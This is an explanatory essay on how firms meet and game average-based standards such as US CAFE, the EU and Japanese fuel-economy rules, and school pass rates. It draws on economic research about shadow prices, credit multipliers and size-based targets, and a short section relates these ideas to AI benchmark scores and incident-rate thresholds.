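# How average-based standards are gamed, and what this means for AI evaluation thresholds

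## What is an average-based standard, and why do regulators use one?

In the United States, the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) program, which Congress created in 1975, sets a standard for the average miles per gallon (mpg) of all the new cars a manufacturer sells in a model year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the figure that average has to reach. Individual cars don't have to reach it, so a company can sell a car that gets 18 mpg if it also sells enough more efficient ones to bring the average up to the standard. According to DieselNet's *USA*, a reference page on American vehicle standards, the original aim was to double the average for cars from 13.6 mpg in 1974 to 27.5 mpg by 1985, and manufacturers reached 27.0 mpg.

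An average-based standard limits the mean over a group of units rather than the value of each unit. Banks, schools and hospitals work under such standards, which have also begun to appear in rules and proposals for artificial intelligence.

There are two obvious alternatives. A per-unit limit is a rule that every single unit must meet. A pass-share standard is a rule on the proportion of units that clear a cut-off, for instance that 90% of cars must do so. The three can give different verdicts on the same fleet. Suppose a regulator wants cars to use no more than 4 gallons per 100 miles, and three companies sell ten cars each:

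| Gallons per 100 miles | Average of 4 or less | Every car at 4 or less | 90% of cars at 4 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cars use 3, one uses 10 | Pass (3.7) | Fail | Pass |
| Nine cars use 3, one uses 20 | Fail (4.7) | Fail | Pass |
| Five cars use 2, five use 5 | Pass (3.5) | Fail | Fail (50%) |

A pass share counts failures regardless of their size, so the car that burns 20 gallons lowers it by the same amount as the one that burns 10. An average reflects the size of each failure, but good units can offset bad ones.

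Regulators sometimes combine per-unit limits with averages. The National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies for Improving Light-Duty Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2021) explains that in China, each new vehicle must stay under a maximum fuel consumption for its weight, and since 2012 each manufacturer has also had to meet a target for its average. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also used both in its greenhouse gas standards for cars from model year 2012, setting a fleet average for carbon dioxide and fixed per-mile caps for nitrous oxide and methane. According to DieselNet, the EPA set those caps above what cars emitted at the time because they were meant only to keep emissions of the two gases from rising.

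### Six choices inside every average

Whoever writes an average-based standard has to decide what the units are, how much each one counts, over what period and in which groups they are averaged, how they are tested, and what number the average is compared with. In CAFE, the unit is a new car or light truck, and how much it counts in the average depends on the number sold. For a time, the EPA's program counted each alternative-fuel vehicle as between 1.3 and 2 vehicles, which improved a manufacturer's average without a change to any car.

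The averaging window, the period over which results are averaged, is one model year. Domestic cars, imported cars and light trucks are separate categories, each with its own average. The measurement combines results from two laboratory driving cycles, with the city cycle counting for 55% and the highway cycle for 45%.

The threshold for cars was a single number for decades. NHTSA then moved to targets that depend on a vehicle's footprint, roughly the area between its four wheels. The change became binding for light trucks in 2011 and for cars in 2012. Bigger vehicles get easier targets, so each manufacturer has its own required average. This makes CAFE an attribute-based standard, one whose target depends on another feature of the product. The European Union uses weight instead of footprint. UC Davis' *GHG/FE pathway*, a manual for officials who design such rules, gives the EU formula, in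 which every extra 100 kg of car adds about 3.3 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer to the allowance.

### Why 20 and 40 average to 26.7

CAFE does not use the ordinary mean. It uses a sales-weighted harmonic mean: the total number of vehicles, divided by the sum of each model's sales over its fuel economy. With $n_i$ for the number sold of model $i$ and $m_i$ for its mpg,

$$\text{fleet average} = \frac{\sum_i n_i}{\sum_i n_i/m_i}$$

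If a company sells equal numbers of 20 mpg and 40 mpg cars, the ordinary mean of their fuel economy is 30 mpg. The harmonic mean is 2 / (1/20 + 1/40), or about 26.7 mpg.

The lower figure is the right one because the law is about fuel use, and mpg has fuel in the denominator. If each car drives 100 miles, the first burns 5 gallons and the second 2.5, so together they cover 200 miles on 7.5 gallons, or 26.7 mpg. A fleet that averaged 30 mpg would have burned only 6.7 gallons over the same distance. The lower figure is the harmonic mean, which the National Academies describe as the inverse of the ordinary average of fuel consumption rates. The EPA's standard was already in grams per mile, which has emissions in the numerator, so an ordinary average was correct.

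This choice changes which improvements raise a manufacturer's average most. If the company can improve either car by a quarter, taking the 40 mpg car to 50 lifts the harmonic mean to 28.6, while taking the 20 mpg car to 25 lifts it to 30.8, because that saves twice as much fuel. Under an ordinary mean, the company would gain more by improving the 40 mpg car. The harmonic mean also limits how much the efficient car can compensate for the other. If half of sales stay at 20 mpg, the fleet average can never pass 40, even if the other half use no fuel.

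Weighting the average by sales treats every car as if it were driven the same distance, so a gas guzzler driven twice as far does twice the harm without changing the average.

### Averaging, banking and trading

A firm that beats the standard earns compliance credits, which it can save, sell or use to offset a shortfall. In CAFE, the number of credits is ten times the gap between the fleet's average and its requirement, multiplied by the number of vehicles sold. If the company above needed 26.0 mpg and sold 100,000 cars, it would earn 700,000 credits for its surplus of 0.7 mpg.

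Averaging lets a manufacturer offset less efficient models with more efficient ones in the same fleet. Banking lets it do this across years. According to the National Academies, a manufacturer could carry credits forward five years or cover a shortfall with credits earned up to three years later, so the averaging period was in effect much longer than a year. Trading lets a manufacturer with surplus credits sell them to one without. Manufacturers could also transfer credits between their car and truck fleets, up to a cap of 2 mpg.

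In its manual, UC Davis judges these devices by whether they weaken the target. It accepts averaging, trading and banking surpluses, but criticizes banking deficits and using multipliers, which count one vehicle as two. That seems right as long as each credit represents fuel actually saved, because a credit with no saving behind it weakens the standard no matter who uses it or when.

The market for credits was thin for years. In the EPA's program, manufacturers traded less than 1% of the available balance in each year from 2012 to 2015. By 2018 the share was 7.1%, and Fiat Chrysler alone made 71% of the purchases. In 2017 manufacturers traded credits for 48 million metric tons of carbon dioxide and let credits for 76 million expire.

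Firms that still fell short of CAFE could pay a fine, which by model year 2024 was $17 per vehicle in the fleet for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard. Missing by 0.7 mpg on 100,000 cars would have cost $11.9 million. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 repealed the fines, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* cites experts who call the current standards "seemingly inconsequential."

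The standards are looser too. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed in September, rewrote them for model years 2022 to 2031. NHTSA expects a fleet average of 34.9 mpg by 2031, down from an earlier projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). In February, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) had already repealed the parallel greenhouse gas standards. The U.S. Department of Transportation also proposed to end CAFE credit trading from model year 2028. The American record is therefore most useful as a history of the decades when missing the average cost automakers money.

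### The case for averaging

Economists like averages because they let the company, which knows its own costs, choose where to make cuts. Suppose a company sells equal numbers of a sedan and a sport utility vehicle (SUV), and the regulator wants four units of fuel saved per pair. On the sedan, the first unit costs $100 to save, the second $200, the third $300 and the fourth $400. On the SUV, the first costs $300 and the second $600. Under a per-vehicle limit that requires two units from each, the company pays $1,200 per pair. Under an average, it can save the same amount of fuel for $900 by taking three units from the sedan and one from the SUV.

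It stops there because the last unit now costs $300 on either vehicle, and shifting more would raise the total cost. Economists call this equalizing marginal costs. The same logic applies to trading between companies. UC Davis gives the example of one carmaker that specializes in electric and hybrid cars and another that specializes in heavy trucks. The first can beat the standard cheaply and sell its surplus to the second. Under a strict per-vehicle rule, the truck maker might have to drop models or leave parts of the market, while the electric carmaker would have no reason to improve further.

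Buyers also benefit. Someone who tows a boat can still buy a vehicle that can do so, and its price can reflect the company's cost of offsetting it elsewhere in the fleet.

The National Academies review several estimates of how much money credit transfers and trading save, all of them from models. Rubin and colleagues found in 2009 that letting a firm transfer credits between its vehicle classes cut the average cost of compliance by 7% to 10%, and that trade between firms cut it by another 3% to 8%. Kiso, using the 2001 CAFE standards as a base, put the saving from credit trading at $110 million to $140 million. These figures exclude the saving from averaging within a fleet, which may well be larger. The National Academies conclude that transfers between a company's cars and trucks appear to have lowered costs, but they are less sure about trade between companies because there was so little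 of it.

They also apply the same argument to CAFE's separate standards for cars and trucks. If the aim is to save fuel at the lowest cost, a single standard with unlimited trading is better, because the regulator no longer has to guess which class can improve more cheaply.

An average-based standard works only when the harm is interchangeable. A ton of carbon dioxide from a pickup warms the planet as much as a ton from a hatchback, so only the total matters, and the average, together with the number of vehicles and the miles they cover, determines that total. Regulators wouldn't use an average for brake safety, because good brakes on one car don't protect the people in another car whose brakes fail.

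### What counts as gaming

Gaming is most usefully defined as a lawful response that improves the official number but defeats the purpose of the rule. People also use the word for everything from selling more hybrids to falsifying a test, which causes confusion. A carmaker that fits a more efficient engine, cuts the price of its most fuel-efficient model or buys credits from a rival is complying, even if its only motive is to pass, because the rule's designers hoped for these responses. A firm that reports figures it knows to be false, or rigs the test that produces them, is committing fraud.

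For example, the flex-fuel credit let carmakers legally improve their averages without necessarily reducing emissions. A flex-fuel vehicle can run on gasoline or on a blend that is mostly ethanol. According to DieselNet, the official calculation for model years 2012 to 2015 ignored which fuel owners actually used and gave these vehicles much lower carbon dioxide figures than they would otherwise have had. Manufacturers therefore had a strong incentive to sell them, even though a vehicle run only on gasoline saved no ethanol-related emissions. The EPA fixed the problem from model year 2016 by weighting the two fuels according to actual use.

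Even this example is partly ambiguous. The credit was meant to encourage such vehicles, and building them served that purpose, but it didn't serve the other purpose of cutting emissions. Calling something gaming requires a judgment about what the rule is for, and many rules have more than one purpose. The same difficulty arises later in the history of CAFE, when carmakers changed what they sold and how regulators classified it.

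Gaming should also be distinguished from fraud. In 2014 Hyundai and Kia paid a $100 million penalty under the Clean Air Act over an estimated 4.75 million metric tons of excess emissions from their 2012 and 2013 vehicles. A penalty shows that a regulator alleged a breach of the law, but proving fraud also requires showing an intent to deceive. The distinction matters because inspectors and courts can deal with fraud, while lawful gaming usually stops only when somebody rewrites the rule.

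### The two AI counterparts

Rules and proposals for AI use two kinds of average. One is the average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions that evaluators use to score AI models. Each question is a unit, and strength in one subject can offset weakness in another. A rule may set a minimum score or a maximum. The other is an aggregate incident rate, which is the number of harmful events divided by a measure of use, such as miles, hours or conversations. A large amount of uneventful use can offset a cluster of serious harm. How well the case for fleet averages applies to AI depends on whether wrong answers, or incidents, are interchangeable in the way gallons of gasoline are.

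## What does an average reward a firm for doing?

Suppose a carmaker has to keep the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars at or below 100 grams per kilometer (g/km). It sells a gasoline car that emits 120 g/km and an electric car that officially emits nothing. Each gasoline car is 20 g/km over the limit and each electric car is 100 g/km under it, so one electric car offsets five gasoline cars, bringing the average of the six to exactly 100 g/km.

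Now suppose the company earns $2,000 on each gasoline car and could sell more of them if the rule allowed it. Selling one more electric car lets it sell five more gasoline cars and earn another $10,000, so it would be willing to lose almost $10,000 on the electric car.

### The implicit tax and subsidy

The general version takes a few lines of algebra. Write $q_i$ for the number of cars of model $i$ that the firm sells, $e_i$ for the emissions of that model and $s$ for the limit. The rule is

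$$\frac{\sum_i q_i e_i}{\sum_i q_i} \le s$$

Multiplying both sides by the total number of cars and moving everything to the left gives

$$\sum_i q_i (e_i - s) \le 0$$

Each gasoline car adds 20 to this sum, each electric car subtracts 100, and the total may not exceed zero.

The firm chooses its quantities to make its profit, $\Pi$, as large as possible within the rule. The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price, $\lambda$, on the constraint and subtract the resulting cost from profit:

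$$\mathcal{L} = \Pi(q_1, \dots, q_n) - \lambda \sum_i q_i (e_i - s)$$

At the best choice, selling slightly more or less of any model makes no difference to $\mathcal{L}$, which means that

$$\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial q_i} = \lambda (e_i - s)$$

The left side is the marginal profit on model $i$, or what the firm earns by selling one more. Without the rule, the firm would keep selling each model until its marginal profit fell to zero. Under the rule, it sells fewer cars above the limit, stopping while one more would still be profitable, and more cars below the limit, selling the last of them at a loss.

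Economists call $\lambda$ a shadow price, meaning the extra profit the firm could make if the rule allowed it one more gram. In the example it is $100, so the rule works like a tax of $2,000 on each gasoline car and a subsidy of $10,000 on each electric one. A car that emits exactly 100 g/km is neither taxed nor subsidized. If the firm's cars would have averaged less than 100 anyway, $\lambda$ is zero and the rule changes nothing.

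Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) derived this result for low carbon fuel standards, which limit the average carbon emissions per unit of energy in the fuel a company sells. California's governor ordered one in 2007. In the paper's model, each fuel's price equals its marginal cost plus $\lambda$ times the difference between its carbon intensity and the limit.

No money goes to or from the government. When the firm is exactly at the limit, the taxes and subsidies cancel out (five times $2,000 is $10,000), so in effect the gasoline cars pay for the electric one. If firms can trade credits, $\lambda$ becomes the same for all of them, and anyone can calculate it from the credit price. Holland and colleagues note that the limit then applies to the market as a whole and need not hold for any single firm.

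The rule also rewards a firm for improving a car. Cutting one gram from any model is worth $100 per car, whether that model started at 120 grams or 60, so a firm that sells 100,000 of a model gains $10 million for each gram it cuts.

When the rule sets a minimum instead of a maximum, the implicit tax falls on whatever is below the line and the subsidy goes to whatever is above it. A required pass rate works the same way, because a pass rate is an average of ones and zeros. Holland and colleagues find that No Child Left Behind, the American law that required a certain percentage of students to pass standardized tests, created an implicit tax on low-achieving students and a subsidy on high-achieving ones. If a school needs 90%, each pass is 0.1 above the line and each failure is 0.9 below, so it takes nine passes to make up for one failure. A school where 85 of 100 students pass can reach 90%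 by teaching five more of them enough to pass, or by keeping six of the failing students out of the test, since 85 out of 94 is 90.4%. Holland and colleagues caution that administrators at the lower grade levels may have little scope to change who takes the exams.

### How total emissions can rise while the average falls

Every car below the limit gets the subsidy, even if it pollutes. A gasoline car that emits 90 g/km would get $1,000 in the example, whereas under a carbon tax its owner would pay for all 90 grams. Holland and colleagues therefore conclude that a limit on average carbon intensity can't produce the efficient amount of each fuel as long as the cleaner fuel emits any carbon. The limit rightly makes dirty fuel more expensive relative to clean fuel, but it also makes clean fuel too cheap.

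A firm can therefore bring its average down by selling fewer dirty cars or by selling more of the cleaner ones, and the two have opposite effects on the atmosphere. Suppose it starts with 100 cars at 120 g/km and 100 cars at 90 g/km. The table shows three ways to reach an average of 100, with the total emitted when every car drives one kilometer:

| | Cars at 120 g/km | Cars at 90 g/km | Average | Total grams |
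|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 100 | 105 | 21,000 |
| Sell fewer of the dirtier car | 50 | 100 | 100 | 15,000 |
| Do some of both | 65 | 130 | 100 | 19,500 |
| Mostly sell more of the cleaner car | 80 | 160 | 100 | 24,000 |

In the last row, the firm meets the standard and sells fewer of its dirtier cars than before, but emits 14% more. Total emissions are the average multiplied by the number of cars, so when the average falls from 105 to 100, total emissions still rise if the number of cars grows from 200 to more than 210. Kwoka found a similar effect for CAFE in 1983, using a model of a monopoly carmaker. Holland and colleagues report that total sales in the model could rise and cancel some or all of the fuel savings.

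They give two reasons why this might happen. One is that demand for the cleaner product may respond more strongly to price. If a small subsidy brings in many new buyers for the 90 g/km car, while a tax on the 120 g/km car puts off only a few, the extra clean cars can emit more than the missing dirty ones would have. The other is that the limit may be lax. With a limit of 115, the 120 g/km car is only 5 grams over and the 90 g/km car is 25 grams under, so the subsidy is five times the tax. With a limit of 95, the tax is five times the subsidy. Loosening an average standard therefore changes the balance between subsidy and tax as well as the standard's strength, and Holland and colleagues show that in some cases the best standard is one too loose to have any effect.

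The researchers simulated a national standard for gasoline and ethanol, using a range of plausible figures for supply and demand, and found that emissions were unlikely to rise. Under one set of assumptions, a 10% cut in carbon intensity reduced emissions by 45%. The bigger problem was cost. A 10% cut in intensity cost between $307 and $2,272 per metric ton of emissions avoided, while a modified rule that achieved the same reduction cost between $60 and $868.

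The modified rule divides each firm's emissions by the amount of energy it sold in the past instead of the amount it sells now, so selling more clean fuel no longer raises the firm's emissions limit. In the notation above, the constraint becomes $\sum_i q_i e_i \le s Q_0$, where $Q_0$ is the fixed historical quantity. The implicit tax on each unit becomes $\lambda e_i$, so the rule taxes every fuel that pollutes. The subsidy existed only because a firm could increase the denominator by selling more.

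An ordinary average standard also gives no credit for using less. Holland and colleagues point out that carpooling, driving less and taking the bus are the surest ways to cut emissions, but these don't help a fuel company comply because they reduce fuel sales along with carbon.

### When one improvement loosens the limit on everything else

Suppose the firm is at its limit of 100, and a city persuades one more resident to buy one of the firm's electric cars. The firm's average drops slightly below 100, which lets it sell five more gasoline cars. It has every reason to do so, because the rule was already making it turn away profitable gasoline sales. Once it sells them, the average is back at 100, and the city's effort has changed only who drives which kind of car.

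*Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009) analyzes this effect for a plan by 14 American states to limit greenhouse gases per mile more strictly than the federal government did. Suppose a carmaker sells half its cars in those states and averages 100 g/km everywhere, exactly the national limit. The states then require 90. Once the carmaker complies, its national average is 95, so it can let its cars in the other states rise to 110. If every manufacturer is only just meeting the national limit, and the stricter rule doesn't lead to new technology, a small tightening by the states produces no net reduction in emissions from new cars.

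The offset may be smaller than that because some manufacturers already beat the national standard by a wide margin, so the extra room is worth nothing to them. Others can sell more large cars in the remaining states only by cutting prices, which at some point stops being worthwhile. If our carmaker's cars in those states would average 105 with no limit, they will go to 105 rather than 110, and the states with the stricter limit keep half of their gain. Goulder and colleagues still estimate an overall offset of around 70% in simulations that account for such limits and for people keeping old cars longer.

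In their model, new technology helps the plan only slightly, even though a better engine developed for the strict states can go into cars everywhere. Cheaper fuel savings make the national limit easier to meet, so $\lambda$ falls, and carmakers respond by selling more inefficient cars in the states without the stricter rule. As long as the national average binds, it determines the total, so improvements in one place are offset elsewhere.

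If emissions were taxed at $100 per gram instead, selling an electric car in one city wouldn't change the tax on any other car, so it wouldn't make it easier to sell dirtier cars elsewhere. In a paper with Robert Stavins, Goulder concludes that emission prices usually avoid this problem, as do federal rules that don't let manufacturers average across states.

Offsetting can be useful. In the sedan and SUV example, it saved the company $300 per pair of vehicles, and a regulator who only wants an average of 100 still gets that average. It becomes a problem when people expect an improvement in one part of the group to improve the total, or when the part that gets worse matters more than the part that improves.

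### Counting one car as two

If a multiplier like the EPA's makes the electric car count twice, that car offsets ten gasoline cars. The official average is then 10 times 120, divided by 12 cars, or 100 g/km. But there are only 11 cars, and their real average is 109 g/km.

Under a binding limit, an extra electric car leaves the fleet's real average emissions unchanged if it is counted once, but raises them if it is counted twice. Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek (2016), in *Alternative Fuel Vehicle Adoption Increases Fleet Gasoline Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, studied the American rules, which counted an electric car as two cars and a plug-in hybrid as 1.6. They estimated that a single 2017 Ford Focus Electric could allow its maker up to 45 tons of additional emissions. Azevedo told Green Car Reports that the extra carbon dioxide would total between 30 and 70 million metric tons. The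 EPA had accepted some loss of this kind for a short period to get electric car sales started, which is a reasonable bet if early sales make later ones cheaper.

The bet can fail because a multiplier can reduce the market share of electric cars, as Gillingham (2021) shows in *Designing Fuel-Economy Standards in Light of Electric Vehicles*. To sell 100 gasoline cars, the firm in the example needs 20 electric cars if each counts once, but only 10 if each counts twice. The multiplier doubles the subsidy per electric car for any given $\lambda$, but it also makes the standard easier to meet, which lowers $\lambda$. Either effect can be larger. E&E News describes Gillingham's finding as meaning that carmakers might sell just enough electric cars to relieve the pressure on the rest of the fleet.

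Counting an electric car's emissions as zero has a similar effect if fossil fuels generate its electricity. If the power plants emitted 40 grams for each kilometer it drives, counting those emissions would let it offset three gasoline cars instead of five.

Despite this, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to bring extra weights back by counting electric cars under 4.2 meters long as 1.3 cars, according to electrive (2025). Two of them would then offset 13 of the gasoline cars in the example instead of 10. Three committees of the European Parliament have since backed extra credit for small electric cars made in the EU, and the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026).

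### Two fleets with the same average can do different amounts of harm

So far every gram has done the same damage, as with carbon dioxide. Imagine instead that the cars emit a toxic gas which stays on the street where each one drives, and that doubling the gas on a street does four times the harm to the people who live there. In the table, one unit of harm is the damage from a single car at 100 g/km:

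| Six cars | Average | Harm if every gram is equal | Harm if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 100 | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| One at 0, five at 120 | 100 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Five at 0, one at 600 | 100 | 6 | 36 |

All three fleets pass. For the squared case there is an exact formula:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 = \bar{e}^2 + \text{Var}(e)$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the average, and the variance, $\text{Var}(e)$, is the average squared distance from it. The standard limits the first term but not the second. More generally, when each additional gram does more harm than the one before, an uneven spread of the same total does more harm than an even one, by Jensen's inequality. If each additional gram does less harm than the one before, it is better to concentrate the pollution in one place.

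The firm has no reason to consider these differences in harm, because its implicit tax is the same for every gram. Cutting a gram from a car that emits 600 g/km saves the firm $100, as does cutting a gram from one that emits 100 g/km, although the first cut prevents about six times as much harm. If the 600 g/km car is expensive to fix and profitable to sell, it will stay in the fleet. An average safety score for an AI model has the same weakness if a few very bad answers cause most of the harm.

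### Seven ways to pass

A firm that is over its limit can respond in at least seven ways. The table prices each one for a single car, using the $100 shadow price from the example:

| Response | Example | Worth to the firm | Real emissions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Re-engineer a 120 g/km car to emit 110 | $1,000 | Fall by 10 g |
| Mix shift | Sell an electric car in place of a 120 g/km car | $12,000 | Fall by 120 g |
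| Reclassification | Move a 120 g/km car to a class with a limit of 130 | $3,000 | No change |
| Leaving units out | Obtain an exemption for a 120 g/km car | $2,000 | No change |
| Enlarging the denominator | Sell an additional 90 g/km car | $1,000 | Rise by 90 g |
| Choosing when or where to be measured | Register a 120 g/km car in a year with room to spare | $2,000 | No change |
| Improving only the measured result | Get a 120 g/km car to test at 110 | $1,000 | No change |

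The values show how much relief each response gives under the rule, excluding its cost and any profit the firm gains or loses on the sale. The figure for reclassification assumes that the firm can use a surplus in one class to cover a shortfall in another. The last column shows only the immediate effect and excludes any additional gasoline cars that a firm at its limit can sell with the room it gains.

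A firm gains as much from getting the test to show 10 grams less as from re-engineering a car to emit 10 grams less, because both lower the average by the same amount. The firm will therefore pick whichever is cheaper, unless its conscience, its reputation or an inspector stops it. New engines are expensive, while getting a car into a different category may take only some paperwork or a slightly different design.

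None of the seven requires deception. A firm can openly reclassify cars, get exemptions, sell more clean cars or pick a convenient year, if the rule allows it. Leaving units out becomes fraud when the firm hides cars it knows the rule covers. Improving only the measured result can be legal, but it becomes fraud when the firm rigs the test or lies about it.

The rules can even let a firm choose when it is measured. Leroy (2026) reports in *Industrie automobile* that the European Parliament's environment committee voted in November 2026 to average carmakers' emissions over the three years from 2029 to 2031. France and Germany had wanted to average only 2030 and 2031. Under a constant limit of 100, a carmaker that averaged 110 in the first year, 100 in the second and 90 in the third would fail if the first year were judged alone but pass over all three, provided it sold the same number of cars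 each year. This does almost no harm to the climate if emissions do fall in the third year. It also gives the company a reason to delay its electric models until the end of the period.

A car's official emissions can also be lower because of what regulators assume about how it is driven. A plug-in hybrid runs partly on its battery and partly on gasoline, and its official emissions in the EU depend on a "utility factor," the share of driving that regulators assume is electric. The Commission had planned to lower that share in November 2026. According to Potter, in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*, it has now proposed to keep the more generous assumption until 2030. For simplicity, suppose a hybrid emits 150 g/km on gasoline and nothing on its battery, and a firm's cars must average 100 g/km. If regulators assume that 80% of the hybrid's driving is electric, its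 official figure is 30 g/km, and two such hybrids offset seven cars at 120 g/km. If they assume 50%, the figure is 75 g/km, and the two hybrids offset only two and a half.

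## How have carmakers met fleet averages by changing what they sell and how it is classified?

US regulators have set an easier standard for light trucks than for cars since the early years of CAFE, when most light trucks were pickups and vans that people bought for work. From model year 1996 to 2004, a company's cars had to average 27.5 mpg and its light trucks only 20.7. The light-truck category also includes minivans and most SUVs, and its share of new vehicles grew from about a fifth in 1975 to more than 60% in 2022, according to the EPA's annual *Automotive Trends Report*.

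### Turning a car into a truck

A vehicle can qualify as a light truck in several ways. According to S&P Global, a data company, one was to have three rows of seats and rear seats that fold flat, stow away or come out easily. Another is off-road ability. This requires meeting four of five specifications, such as ground clearance and the steepest slope the vehicle can approach without hitting its bumper, and having either four-wheel drive or a loaded weight rating above 6,000 pounds. So the front-wheel-drive version of a small crossover (an SUV built like a car) often counts as a car, while the four-wheel-drive version, which burns more fuel, counts as a truck and has an easier target.

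Engineers can design a vehicle to meet these tests, and Chrysler and Subaru did so openly. An earlier version of the seat test didn't require a third row. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small hatchback launched in 2000, passed it because its rear seats came out and left a flat floor. In 2004 Subaru raised the Outback, including the sedan version, far enough off the ground to be classified as a truck.

A carmaker can gain twice from such a move. Suppose a company has to average 27.5 mpg for cars and 20.7 for trucks, and it sells 80 sedans at 28 mpg, 20 crossovers at 24 mpg and 100 pickups at 20.2 mpg:

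| | Crossovers count as cars | Crossovers count as trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Car average | 27.1 (fail) | 28.0 (pass) |
| Truck average | 20.2 (fail) | 20.7 (pass) |
| Average of all 200 vehicles | 23.1 | 23.1 |

The crossover is less fuel-efficient than a typical car but more efficient than a typical truck, so reclassifying it from car to truck raises the average fuel economy of both fleets. The company then meets both standards it had failed, although its vehicles burn as much fuel as before.

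The split also doesn't stop the whole market from shifting toward trucks. If every company exactly meets the standards of 27.5 mpg for cars and 20.7 mpg for trucks, and trucks are 20% of sales, new vehicles average 25.8 mpg. If trucks are half of sales, the average is 23.6 mpg and fuel use per mile is 9% higher, even though every company still meets both standards. Something like this happened between 1987 and 2004. Both standards rose slightly, but the EPA's estimate of real-world fuel economy for new vehicles fell from 22.0 to 19.3 mpg as the truck share rose from under 30% to about half.

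It is harder to say how much of that shift the rule caused. Gasoline was cheap for most of the period, and many families liked SUVs. Congress had also exempted light trucks from the gas guzzler tax, and a 25% tariff protected American pickups from imports. The National Research Council (2002), in *Effectiveness and Impact of Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standards*, concluded that the easier truck standard gave carmakers a reason to invest in minivans and SUVs and promote them over large cars and station wagons, but that other causes were at least as important. The 9% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect the split could have had through a shift of that size.

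The easier target for light trucks remained through several revisions of the program. For its 2024 standards, NHTSA first proposed that light trucks improve by 24% by 2032 but settled for 14% by 2031, according to SEMA News, a trade publication for makers of car parts.

### Making cars bigger

The footprint rule lets a carmaker get an easier target without changing category. For cars of model year 2012, the target was about 36 mpg for anything up to 41 square feet and about 28 mpg for anything above 56. In between, it followed a straight line in fuel use:

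$$\text{gallons per 100 miles} = 0.61 + 0.053 \times \text{footprint in square feet}$$

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, place the Honda Fit on this line at 40 square feet, the Ford Fusion at 46 and the Chrysler 300 at 53. The formula gives the Fusion a target of 32.8 mpg. If Ford moved the axles a little over two inches farther apart, the car's footprint would grow by a square foot and its target would fall to 32.2 mpg. This would help Ford comply as much as cutting the car's fuel use by 1.7%, minus any extra fuel the longer body burns.

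The general version extends the earlier algebra. Write $a_i$ for the size of model $i$ and $s(a_i)$ for the emissions limit at that size. The rule becomes

$$\sum_i q_i \big(e_i - s(a_i)\big) \le 0$$

and the firm's best choice of size satisfies

$$\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial a_i} = -\lambda q_i s'(a_i)$$

The left side is the change in profit from making the model slightly bigger. Without the rule, the firm would stop at the size where this reached zero. The rule leads it to go further and accept a loss on the additional size, because the looser limit is worth more. The strength of the incentive depends on $s'(a_i)$, the slope of the line. At a shadow price of $100 per gram and a slope of 3.3 grams per 100 kg, as in the European formula, adding 100 kg to a car is worth $330. Ito and Sallee show that the resulting waste is greater when firms can change the attribute more easily.

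*Design Incentives to Increase Vehicle Size Created from the U.S. Footprint-Based Fuel Economy Standards* (Whitefoot and Skerlos, 2012) simulates how much carmakers would enlarge their vehicles in response to these standards. In the model, competing companies can change their vehicles' dimensions, add fuel-saving technology or give up some acceleration. Nobody knows exactly how much buyers value size, so Whitefoot and Skerlos ran the model under a wide range of assumptions. Average size increased by 2% to 32%, except when buyers cared very little about size and a great deal about acceleration. The increase in size lowered fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg and raised emissions by 5% to 15%. The incentive to enlarge vehicles was stronger for light trucks than for cars.

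The simulated range of 2% to 32% is better evidence that the footprint rule makes vehicles bigger than of how much bigger. EPA data show that average footprint rose roughly 5% between 2008 and 2022, near the bottom of that range, and part of the increase came from buyers switching from sedans to SUVs and pickups. So the rule probably made American vehicles somewhat bigger, but by much less than it could have under the model's more extreme assumptions.

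### Adding weight in Japan

The evidence of manipulation is clearer in Japan, because fuel-economy targets there fell in steps as a car's weight rose. Under the 2010 targets, a car that weighed 1,265 kg had to achieve 16.0 km per liter, but one that weighed 1,266 kg had to achieve only 13.0. A company that added 16 kg to a 1,250 kg model could lower that model's target by almost a fifth.

If carmakers chose weights only to suit their customers, the number of cars would change smoothly with weight. If they add weight to reach a step, such as the one at 1,266 kg, there will be too many cars just above the step and too few below it. Economists call this pile-up bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the parts of the distribution away from the steps, then compare the curve with the actual number of cars at each step. If the curve predicts 1,000 cars at a step and there are 3,000,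 about 2,000 have come from lower weights, and the gap left at those weights shows roughly how much weight carmakers added.

With this method, Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the policy, by 110 kg on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which worked against the purpose of the rule, and are more dangerous to people outside them. A rough calculation puts the cost of the extra deaths at about $1 billion a year, based on estimates of how deaths rise with vehicle weight and the standard value that economists put on a life.

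A smooth line like the American one produces no such pile-up. Ford could stretch every model by an inch and a chart of footprints would look ordinary. A smooth rule therefore makes gaming harder to detect, but it also removes the large reward for crossing a step by a few kilograms.

### Why regulators tie targets to size

A serious argument for size-based targets is that they let the industry save the same amount of fuel for less money. Ito and Sallee compare the Honda Accord with the smaller Volkswagen Jetta. Under a single standard, the Accord would need a much larger improvement, and the last gallon saved would probably cost Honda more than it cost Volkswagen. With a target for each size, the two cars need about the same improvement, so the cost of saving the last gallon is closer to equal for the two companies.

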